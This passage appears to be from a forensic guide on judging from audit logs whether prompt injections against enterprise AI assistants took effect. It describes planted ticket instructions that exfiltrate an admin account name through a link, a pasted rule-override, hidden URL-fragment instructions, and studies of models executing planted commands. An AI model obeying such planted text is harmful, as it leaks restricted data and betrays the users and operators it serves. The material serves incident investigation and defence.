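An empty AccessedResources list can also have harmless causes. Copilot may have answered without opening any document, or the user may already have had the document open, in which case it can appear under a different field, Contexts. In one of Microsoft's sample records of Copilot use in Word, the file AboutElephants.docx appears under Contexts while AccessedResources is empty. Until about May 2024, the list was also empty for questions about Teams meetings, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024).

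When a person opens a SharePoint file, the log records a FileAccessed event, but when Copilot reads the file for them, the log records a CopilotInteraction event instead. Korman considers this correct because the person did not open the file directly. However, someone who searches the runbook's access history only for FileAccessed events would miss every reading through Copilot.

From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, also failed to log when administrators published an assistant or made certain changes to its sharing, sign-in or logging settings. Knowles (2026), writing for the monitoring company Datadog, says that Microsoft rated this flaw "important" as well and restored the logging. If someone had shared an assistant with the wrong group during that period, their company might have no record of who did it.

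### Other logging systems

Unlike Copilot's audit record, the model-call log in Amazon's Bedrock service stores full requests and responses. It is off by default, but customers can turn it on. If Fennimore built its assistant on Bedrock and sent the model each assembled context, the log would contain every runbook passage the model received. Fennimore could then use the log to answer questions that it couldn't answer from Copilot's audit record, but it would also be storing far more restricted text.

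OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, so that different monitoring tools can read the same data. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for details such as the model, the number of tokens and the tools called. The versions published in 2025 leave out message content by default. Their suggested approach for companies handling sensitive data is to store the content separately and log only a reference to it.

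A shared format makes records easier to combine, but it can't add information the application didn't record. Fennimore's software would still have to record, for example, which documents its permission filter removed.

### The record an investigator needs

The next table lists what Fennimore's assistant should record for each answer. The last column compares this with the common fields Microsoft documents for Copilot and the text it keeps in mailboxes.

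| What to record | Question it answers | Documented for Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| User, groups and permissions at that moment | Was this person allowed to read the document then? | User and time, but not the permissions |
| Exact input, with pasted or prefilled parts marked | Did the user write the command? | Text, but no marking |
| Each search and what started it | Why did the assistant look for this document? | Whether it used web search |
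| Passage identifiers, versions and authors | Which text was available to the model, and who could have planted an instruction in it? | Documents, and the exact version if the company retains it |
| Each permission decision and the label behind it | Did the filter run, and what information did it use? | Policies that blocked or restricted access |
| The assembled context or its hash | What exactly did the model receive? | No |
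| Model version and settings | Can someone run the request again under the same conditions? | Model name and version |
| Tool calls, with their contents and approvals | What did the assistant do, and who agreed to it? | Plugins, and actions on files |
| Output, recipient and outbound links | What left the system, and where did it go? | Response text and links |

The log has to record permissions as they were when the assistant answered. If the engineer who moved to sales reads the runbook before the index picks up the change, and someone investigates a week later using current permissions, it will look as if the filter failed to run. A record of the filter's decision would show that it ran with an outdated list of groups, so the record should include the date of the permission data as well as the result.

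A search log has to distinguish searches the application ran on the user's question from searches the model requested later. In GeminiJack, the employee's question led to one search and the planted instruction led to another, both with the employee's permissions. If the log contained only the employee's name and the query about sales emails, the employee would appear to have asked for those emails. Linking each search to the step that requested it would prevent this mistake.

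If an answer came from a cache, the record should identify the original request, since the assistant may not have run a search for the person who received the cached answer. It should also identify the session that received the answer. Without the session, an investigator could not detect a delivery fault such as Google's in September 2025.

A log of the links in an answer doesn't show whether data left, because the browser may have blocked an image or the employee may never have clicked the link. Fennimore would also need the network's record of outgoing requests. That record would have to include requests that Fennimore's own services made for the browser, because the data in EchoLeak and SearchLeak left through Microsoft's servers.

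### Recording a hash of the context

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length string. The same text always produces the same string, and with a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Fennimore could store

*h* = hash(*context*)

and keep the system prompt, documents and messages in their normal places. An investigator would later rebuild the context from the recorded versions and compute the hash again. If the two strings match, the investigator has exactly the text that the model received.

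If two texts differ by even one space, their hashes will be completely different and won't show where the change is. Fennimore should therefore also store a separate hash for each passage. If four of the five match, the investigator knows which document to examine. A hash cannot restore text, so this method fails if someone has deleted the old version of the ticket.

Hashes of short texts can also reveal what they were meant to hide. If a passage contains only a six-digit code, anyone with the hash can try all million possibilities in about a second. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this as long as the people who read the log don't have the key.

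### A log that copies the runbook

Storing full text would make investigations much easier, but it would also copy the runbook into the log. If engineers ask 40 questions about failover a day and each answer uses five runbook passages, a log kept for 180 days would contain

40 × 5 × 180 = 36,000

copies of those passages. Deleting a password from the runbook would not remove it from any of them.

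Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat logs as a separate place from which private data can leak, with its own protections. They also list people with privileged access to logs as possible attackers. For Fennimore, this means that the rule for the assistant's users should apply to the log's readers. If *r* is a person reading a full-text record, then every document in the recorded context should be one that *r* may read:

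*C* ⊆ *A*(*r*)

The same restriction should cover the answer, since a paraphrase can also reveal what the runbook says. A support manager who reviews conversations for quality would then see records of customers' questions but not records of on-call engineers' questions.

Detailed logs also create legal risks. Office 365 for IT Pros describes a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opened a file, the other side in a lawsuit could demand the file as potentially relevant, even if Copilot looked at it only briefly while searching. Logging affects employees' privacy too, because the questions they ask can reveal mistakes, health problems or complaints about colleagues.

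Keeping too little in the logs also causes problems. If Fennimore stores only document names, it may be unable to tell a customer whether an exposure included the administrator account or only the expected length of a failover. It might then have to assume that the whole runbook was exposed and replace every password in it.

A reasonable compromise is to store identifiers, permission decisions and hashes for every answer, and to keep one protected copy of each document version. Fennimore could keep the complete context for a shorter period when the assistant uses a tool, sends something outside the company or reads text that an outsider wrote. It should not rely on a detector alone to decide when to keep full text, because it would then have the least evidence about the attacks the detector missed.

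Most staff who monitor the assistant would need only the metadata. Opening the full text could require a second person's approval and create its own log entry. Microsoft similarly has separate roles for audit records and message content, but its export interface returns both together, so Fennimore would have to protect the exported data as carefully as the runbook. Log text is also untrusted input to any model that reads it, because it can contain injected instructions.

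## Deciding from the record whether an injection took effect

Suppose Fennimore builds its own assistant and logs who asked each question, which passages the model received, what the permission filter allowed or blocked, and what left the system. An investigator who suspects an injection can then apply four tests, in order of strength.

| Test | What the investigator has to establish | What it supports |
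|---|---|---|
| Source | Text that reads like an instruction reached the model from a source without instruction authority | Someone may have attempted an injection |
| Departure | The assistant did something that the user's request did not call for | The answer needs an explanation |
| Match | Details of the departure match the text | The text probably caused the departure |
| Replay | The departure disappears when the investigator runs the request again without the text | The text caused the departure |

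For a direct injection, the investigator looks for a departure from the operator's rules instead.

### Five log records

Two of the following invented records involve ticket 4471, which a stranger submitted through Fennimore's web form. Most of the ticket is a complaint about a slow failover. In the last paragraph, the stranger asks any AI system that reads it to find the administrator account's name in the runbook and put it in a link to an outside website.

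| Record | User and input | Searches and permission decisions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failover steps | The on-call engineer asks how to start a failover | The question retrieves four runbook passages, and the filter allows them | The runbook's commands, in order |
| Summary with a link | The on-call engineer asks for a summary of ticket 4471 | The question retrieves the ticket. The model then requests a search for the administrator account, which retrieves two runbook passages. The filter allows everything | A summary, then a link to an outside website with the account name in its address |
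| Plain summary | A second engineer asks for a summary of ticket 4471 | The question retrieves the ticket, and the filter allows it | A summary of the complaint |
| Unlabelled runbook | A customer asks how long a failover takes | The question retrieves two runbook passages without an access label. The filter treats them as public | The length of each step and the name of the administrator account |
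| Pasted override | A customer asks for the failover steps and gets a refusal, then pastes a text claiming that the assistant's rules no longer apply | Both messages retrieve five runbook passages. The log contains no permission decision | The failover steps |

### Instructions that had no effect

The answer about failover steps is normal use. The engineer asked for the commands in the runbook, and the assistant only displayed them, so it did not depart from the request. The answer is full of commands, and the runbook has no authority of its own to direct the assistant, but the assistant did not act on any of them.

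The model read the same paragraph both times it summarized ticket 4471 but acted on it only once, so the source test alone proves only an attempt. Models also differ widely in how often they follow the same text. In *LogJack*, Harsh Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs that eight models read while debugging. In what Shah calls the active condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never executed a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2 percent of trials. Telling the models not to execute fixes reduced the rate to zero for most of them, but Llama still executed the commands in 30.0 percent of trials.

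A detector run over the log may miss such text. In the same study, Microsoft's detector caught one of 32 attacks inside log entries and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text on its own. Fennimore's investigator should therefore run a detector on each suspicious passage separately as well as on the full context.

The investigator must also establish that the text reached the model, because a ticket can sit in the collection for months without a search retrieving it. If the log lacks passage identifiers, differential replay can help. Liu used this method to label the detectors' test data, comparing each tool output with its clean version. Searching for the attack's exact wording would have been unreliable, because AgentDojo's formatting moves the line breaks in long text. Liu filled every slot where AgentDojo allows an attack, but 585 of the 1,017 outputs matched their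 clean versions and therefore contained no attack.

Fennimore could repeat a recorded search with and without ticket 4471 in the index, if it can restore the index as it was that day. Different results would show that the ticket affected what the search returned. Liu's method never runs a language model, so it can show only that planted text was present and cannot distinguish between the two summaries.

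### Finding the planted passage

An attacker can also spread one instruction over several documents so that none of them looks suspicious alone. In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to find the pieces afterwards. They took 30 products from an online shop, each with seven ordinary reviews, and added three consecutive reviews that together formed an instruction to report poor quality.

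PromptLocate uses a detector trained on text fragments. It looks for the shortest run of reviews, counting from the first, that the detector flags, and sets aside the last review in that run. It repeats this until the detector no longer flags what remains. A further step looks for planted material that contains no instruction but does not fit the surrounding text. The researchers tried two attacks, one with standard wording and one with wording optimised by software.

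| Method | Harmless reviews flagged, standard attack | Planted reviews missed, standard attack | Harmless reviews flagged, optimised attack | Planted reviews missed, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector on each review | 60% | 69% | 19% | 82% |
| Adapted detector on each review | 44% | 32% | 68% | 64% |
| Adapted detector on groups (PromptLocate) | 1% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from checking reviews in groups, because no single review contained the whole instruction. But the attacks changed the summary for only 30.0 percent of products with the standard wording and 56.7 percent with the optimised wording. PromptLocate therefore found planted reviews behind many summaries that the attack had not affected. Finding these reviews helps with cleaning up but does not show whether the injection took effect.

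Every product in this test contained an attack, so the low false alarm rates might not hold for Fennimore's ordinary tickets. The researchers also expect PromptLocate to have limited success against false information that contains no instruction. An online shop can trace a review to an account, but Fennimore's web form accepts tickets from anyone, so finding the planted ticket might not identify its author.

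### Departures without an attack

In the summary with a link, the engineer asked for neither the second search nor the link. The search alone might not mean the injection took effect, since a model summarising a complaint about a slow failover could reasonably look up how long a failover normally takes. Looking up the administrator account is harder to explain as part of that task.

Assistants sometimes do things nobody asked for, even without an attack. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, worked with 694 saved runs in which three commercial models handled tasks in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Fixed authorisation rules determined whether each run contained an incident. In 262 runs, no attack text reached the model, but five of them (1.9 percent) still contained an incident. The other 432 runs, of which 378 delivered an attack, contained 18 incidents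 (4.2 percent). If the lower rate also applied to those 432 runs, about eight of their 18 incidents would have happened anyway:

432 × 5/262 ≈ 8.2

This estimate is rough because the numbers are small and the rules left 277 of the 694 runs unresolved. Still, an investigator who blamed the nearest suspicious text for every departure would often be wrong.

### How much a matching detail proves

The link in the engineer's summary leads to the address in ticket 4471, and the unrequested search was for the account that the ticket named. How strongly such a match counts depends on how likely the same detail would be if the model had ignored the ticket:

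odds after the match = odds before × P(detail | followed) / P(detail | ignored)

A long web address that occurs only in the injected request is extremely unlikely to appear in the output by chance, so finding it there enormously raises the odds that the model followed the request. Suppose the ticket had asked only for a gloomy summary. If the model writes a gloomy summary of such a complaint 90 percent of the time when it follows the request and 60 percent of the time when it ignores it, a gloomy summary multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

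The text also has to come before the action. In the simulated bank, the confirmation of a transfer repeats the recipient's account number, but the assistant cannot have taken the number from the confirmation, which appears only after the transfer. Yun and colleagues therefore counted only earlier records as possible sources, and if several contained the number, they kept them all.

An injection may have taken effect even if the model's actions match only part of the planted command. One model in Harsh Shah's tests removed an obviously malicious part of a command and executed the rest. A model might similarly run the search requested in the ticket but leave out the link.

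### Correct guesses about sources

With thousands of records to read, Fennimore might ask another model to work out which document led to an action. Yun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a part of this job that they could check mechanically.

Before each action, the banking assistant had to list the inputs it relied on, using short labels such as "in-3". A separate table links each label to a record, such as the file containing a bill. The researchers call this link a binding. If the log extract omits the table, a reader may guess that "in-3" refers to the bill because the bill contains the right account number, but can't confirm this from the extract.

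Luna and Sonnet read extracts from 64 cases, with and without the table, and were allowed to answer that the evidence was insufficient. In 28 of the cases, identifying the cited record required the table.

| Reader | Table supplied | Supported findings | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
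| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Most of Sonnet's guesses were correct, so it would have scored well on a test that only compared its answers with the complete log. In a real investigation there may be no complete log, and a reader can't tell a lucky guess from a finding. Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem either, because the two models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels correctly answered or declined to answer in all 64 cases.

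If Fennimore's assistant cites "source 2", the log should therefore record that source 2 was ticket 4471, and which version of the ticket it was. This record shows only what the assistant cited, and a cited source may not have influenced the answer. An injection can also include an instruction to omit a source, as the EchoLeak email did. Yun and colleagues removed the tables deliberately, so their results do not measure how often company logs lack them. They also did not test human investigators.

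### Running the request again

To find out whether the planted paragraph caused the link, the investigator can rerun the engineer's request both with the original ticket and with the paragraph removed from it. These reruns should use saved search results and block outgoing connections so that they don't send the account name to the attacker again.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should support the claim with an experiment of this kind. They also call for a replay with nothing changed. If the link does not return when the model rereads the original ticket, its absence after the paragraph is removed does not show that the paragraph caused it.

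One replay of each version is not enough, because a model's output can vary even when its input does not. *Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, 2026) explains that hosted models vary even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should in theory remove randomness from the model's choice of each token. The computer rounds numbers as it calculates, and the rounding can change with the number of requests it processes at once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that an agent using the model Qwen3-32B completed between 19.8 and 25.2 percent of its tasks in repeated runs with identical settings and a temperature of zero.

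Suppose the link appears in 14 of 20 replays with the original ticket and in none of 20 without the paragraph. Chance is a very poor explanation for such a difference. The true rate without the paragraph could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If the results were 2 of 20 and 0 of 20, the evidence would be much weaker. Even if the paragraph made no difference, two links that turned up by chance in 40 replays would both fall in the first group about 24 percent of the time:

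(20/40) × (19/39) ≈ 0.24

An injection that works once in 50 attempts is even harder to confirm. If the attempts are independent, the investigator has to replay the original ticket about 149 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once.

The investigator has to decide beforehand what counts as the same departure. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that uses replay while an assistant is running, does not require identical actions, because minor details such as the wording of a summary can vary harmlessly. It also allows for the assistant spreading its actions over more steps the second time. For ticket 4471, the investigator could count any replay in which the assistant searches for the administrator account and produces a link to the outside address, however it words the summary.

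### Varying the request as well

Another defence, *AgentSentry* (2026), replays an action under four conditions, with the user's request either kept or replaced by a fixed substitute, and the retrieved content either kept or cleaned. It repeats each condition and measures how often the action survives. Applied to the summary with a link, the results might look like this:

| Request | Original ticket | Planted paragraph removed |
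|---|---|---|
| The engineer's request | Link in 14 of 20 | Link in 0 of 20 |
| Fixed substitute | Link in 13 of 20 | Link in 0 of 20 |

The link hardly depends on what the engineer asked, which suggests that the ticket caused it. If the link had also disappeared with the substitute request, the investigator would need to recheck the original request, because the engineer might have told the assistant to follow any instructions in the ticket and so unknowingly delegated authority to a stranger.

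Removing a paragraph also shortens the context, which might itself affect the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's list of useful changes includes replacing part of the history with harmless text of the same length, and keeping the words but changing only their apparent source. They cite a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the software presented it as coming from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in the model's own reasoning. Fennimore should therefore keep the ticket's role marker the same in every replay unless it is testing the marker.

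### Where a replay can go wrong

The replay has to start before the model reads the ticket. If it starts after the search for the administrator account, the runbook passages will still be in the context when the investigator deletes the planted paragraph. If the investigator instead removes the ticket before the search, another passage may take its place, and the replay would measure the ticket's whole effect on the answer, including its effect on what the search found.

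Some outcomes are too unstable to test. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a benchmark from recorded runs of office tasks. They restored each run to an earlier point and repeated the agent's original action five times as a placebo. They kept a failed run only if at most 20 percent of these continuations succeeded, and a successful run only if at least 80 percent did. Of 143 candidates, 103 met the standard. For the other 40, restarting the agent changed the outcome too often.

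This kind of problem can occur even when hashes match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and then restored it. Tools in the environment sometimes failed at random, and a fixed program took the place of the language model. The restored copies had identical hashes and all behaved alike, but they diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20 percent.

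The saved state had left out the current position in the series of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies with each other would not have exposed the fault. Comparing final scores would not have exposed it either, because the divergences did not change any of them. Fennimore's investigator should therefore compare both the steps and the answers of the unedited replay with the original log. A hash of the context confirms that the model received the same text, but it does not cover a search index that has changed or a service that failed to respond the first time.

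### An exposure with no injection to find

The customer who received the length of each failover step had asked an ordinary question, and nothing in the context tried to direct the assistant. The filter ran, found no label on the runbook and treated it as public. A labelling error and an unsafe default caused this exposure.

The investigator can confirm the cause by adding the label to a copy of the index and repeating the search. If the filter now removes the two runbook passages, adding the label is a sufficient repair. One repetition is enough because the filter is deterministic and the test doesn't involve a language model.

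The model disclosed internal procedures to a customer, although Fennimore's system prompt prohibited this. That is a second failure, but rewriting the prompt would still leave the runbook in the customer's context. The company should label the runbook, hide all unlabelled documents by default and search the log for other customers who received passages from the runbook.

### An injection and a missing filter together

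The customer who pasted the override carried out a direct injection. The assistant had refused the same request one message earlier, then gave exactly what the pasted text demanded. But the log contains no permission decision for either message, because the filter never ran. The system had already put five runbook passages in the customer's context when it handled the refused question, so the permission failure came before the injection.

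Suppose the investigator replays the request with and without each fault:

| Filter | Steps disclosed with the override | Steps disclosed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Working | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Removing the override nearly eliminates the exposure, and restoring the filter eliminates it entirely. Judged one at a time, each fault seems to deserve almost all the blame. Jaineet Shah describes this as a general problem with failures that need two causes, because the separate effects add up to about twice the actual effect. The paper's remedy is the Shapley value, which averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. Here there are two orders. Writing the disclosure rates as *v*, with *O* for the override and *F* for the missing filter,

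share of *O* = ½ [(*v*(*O*) − *v*(neither)) + (*v*(*O*, *F*) − *v*(*F*))] = ½ [0 + 0.75] = 0.375

share of *F* = ½ [(*v*(*F*) − *v*(neither)) + (*v*(*O*, *F*) − *v*(*O*))] = ½ [0.05 + 0.80] = 0.425

The shares add up to the observed rate of 0.80. Jaineet Shah tested the method on a synthetic model with two equally responsible steps, and it gave them 0.44 and 0.45. The paper does not validate the method on real incidents.

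Fennimore cannot tell what to repair from the nearly even split, which only describes what produced this disclosure. The missing filter is the root cause because restoring it would keep the runbook out of the context whatever a customer writes. Blocking this override would not prevent the one disclosure in 20 that happened without it, and the customer could try other wording. If the incident report listed only "prompt injection" as the cause, Fennimore might buy a detector and leave the filter switched off.

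### Verdicts and repairs

| Record | Decisive evidence | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failover steps | The engineer asked for the commands, may read them and received nothing else | Normal use | None. If a detector flagged the runbook, record a false alarm |
| Summary with a link | Unrequested search and link, an address found only in the ticket, and no link in 20 replays without the planted paragraph | Indirect injection that took effect | Quarantine the ticket, remove outside links from answers and require approval for searches that outside text could have prompted |
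| Plain summary | The planted paragraph was in the context, but the assistant only summarised the complaint | Attempted injection without visible effect | Quarantine the ticket and check every other answer that used it |
| Unlabelled runbook | An ordinary question, no label on the runbook and a filter that treated it as public | Exposure without an injection | Add the label, hide unlabelled documents and replace any disclosed credentials |
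| Pasted override | Refusal before the override and disclosure after it, with no permission decision either time | Direct injection and permission failure, with the missing filter as root cause | Restore the filter and block answers whenever it does not run |

The verdict on the summary with a link covers only what the model did. The investigator would have to check network records to find out whether the account name reached the attacker.

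### Microsoft's investigation method

According to Microsoft's summary of its playbook for investigating Copilot and Azure AI incidents, the investigator first determines who used the assistant, when, and which services were involved. The next step is to establish what the assistant opened, what data it may have exposed and whether this fits normal behaviour. Only then does the investigator consider signals such as a prompt injection alert or unusual activity. Finally, the investigator judges whether the activity was normal use, a policy violation or a sign of compromise.

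Checking the signals last is sensible because an investigator who starts from an alert is already inclined to conclude that there was an attack. The customer's ordinary question about failover times might trigger no alert, but the investigator would see at the context stage that a customer was reading the runbook.

The three outcomes do not fit all of Fennimore's records. The plain summary was normal use of a malicious ticket, and the customer who received the unlabelled runbook broke no policy. Fennimore would have to record the cause separately from the outcome. Microsoft's summary also omits replay, the strongest test, so the sequence can organise evidence only for the source, departure and match tests.

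In March 2026, Microsoft described a hypothetical attack that is harder to recognise than a leak. A finance analyst receives a link to a trusted news site and asks an AI tool to summarise the article. The part of the link after the # sign contains a hidden instruction to make the summary highly negative. Browsers do not send this part to the website, but the tool includes the full address in its prompt. The analyst gets a biased summary, and no data leaves the company.

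Microsoft divides the response into five steps:

1. Find out which AI tools employees use and which sensitive files are involved.
2. Monitor prompts and unusual AI behaviour.
3. Restrict the tools' access to internal files.
4. Investigate by comparing AI activity with outside web addresses and file access, and change permissions if necessary.
5. Maintain a list of approved tools and train employees to question AI output.

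If the analyst's tool kept the full address, the source test would be easy. The departure and match tests would be weak, because a critical article can produce a negative summary without any instruction. An investigator would have to summarise the article many times with and without the hidden text, and have someone rate the tone of each summary without knowing which version produced it. But Microsoft's analyst used an unapproved tool, and the company may not be able to retrieve prompts from such a tool. The website's records would not help, since the hidden text never reached it.

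### When the cause cannot be determined

Replaying an incident sometimes fails to show whether an injection took effect. Yun and colleagues had one incident that qualified for a removal test. They ran it twice with the suspicious input and twice without, and the incident did not recur in any run. Even if the assistant repeated the action half the time with the input present, it would not appear in either of two replays a quarter of the time. They correctly reported the effect of removal as unidentified.

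Missing records can also lead to a verdict of "cannot be determined". Suppose the stranger edits ticket 4471 after the engineer's summary and Fennimore keeps only the new version. The log still contains the unrequested search and the outside link, so the assistant certainly departed from the request. But the investigator no longer has the paragraph the model read, and cannot compare its details with the link or rerun the original request. The same verdict would be right if the provider had withdrawn the model and newer versions behaved differently, or if a delivery fault and an injection would each explain everything in the log.

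The record may still settle part of the question. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an analyst investigating a false research report from an AI application. The analyst considers three possible causes: an invented answer, manipulated web pages and a poisoned document collection. The log rules out the first two, but it does not show which function call brought in the poisoned text, because the application did not log individual calls. After using the log to narrow the search, the analyst still has 1,518 possible calls to examine in the source code.

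Cai and colleagues built Origin, a tool that traces how data moves through an application's code, and it narrowed each of eight test incidents to one call. That can show developers where to add logging. But if the application did not log the name of the file it loaded, identifying the call does not reveal which of hundreds of documents was poisoned. Origin also works only for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, so it would not suit an assistant whose model decides when to search.

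An incident report should distinguish between a complete log that contains no outside link, a log that never recorded links, and a log whose link records the investigator did not receive. Only the first is evidence that no link existed. For the edited ticket, Fennimore could report that the assistant made an unrequested search and produced an outside link, but that the cause is undetermined and establishing it would require the original version of the ticket. Fennimore should still quarantine the ticket, block outside links and replace the administrator account's password, because none of these steps requires the missing version.
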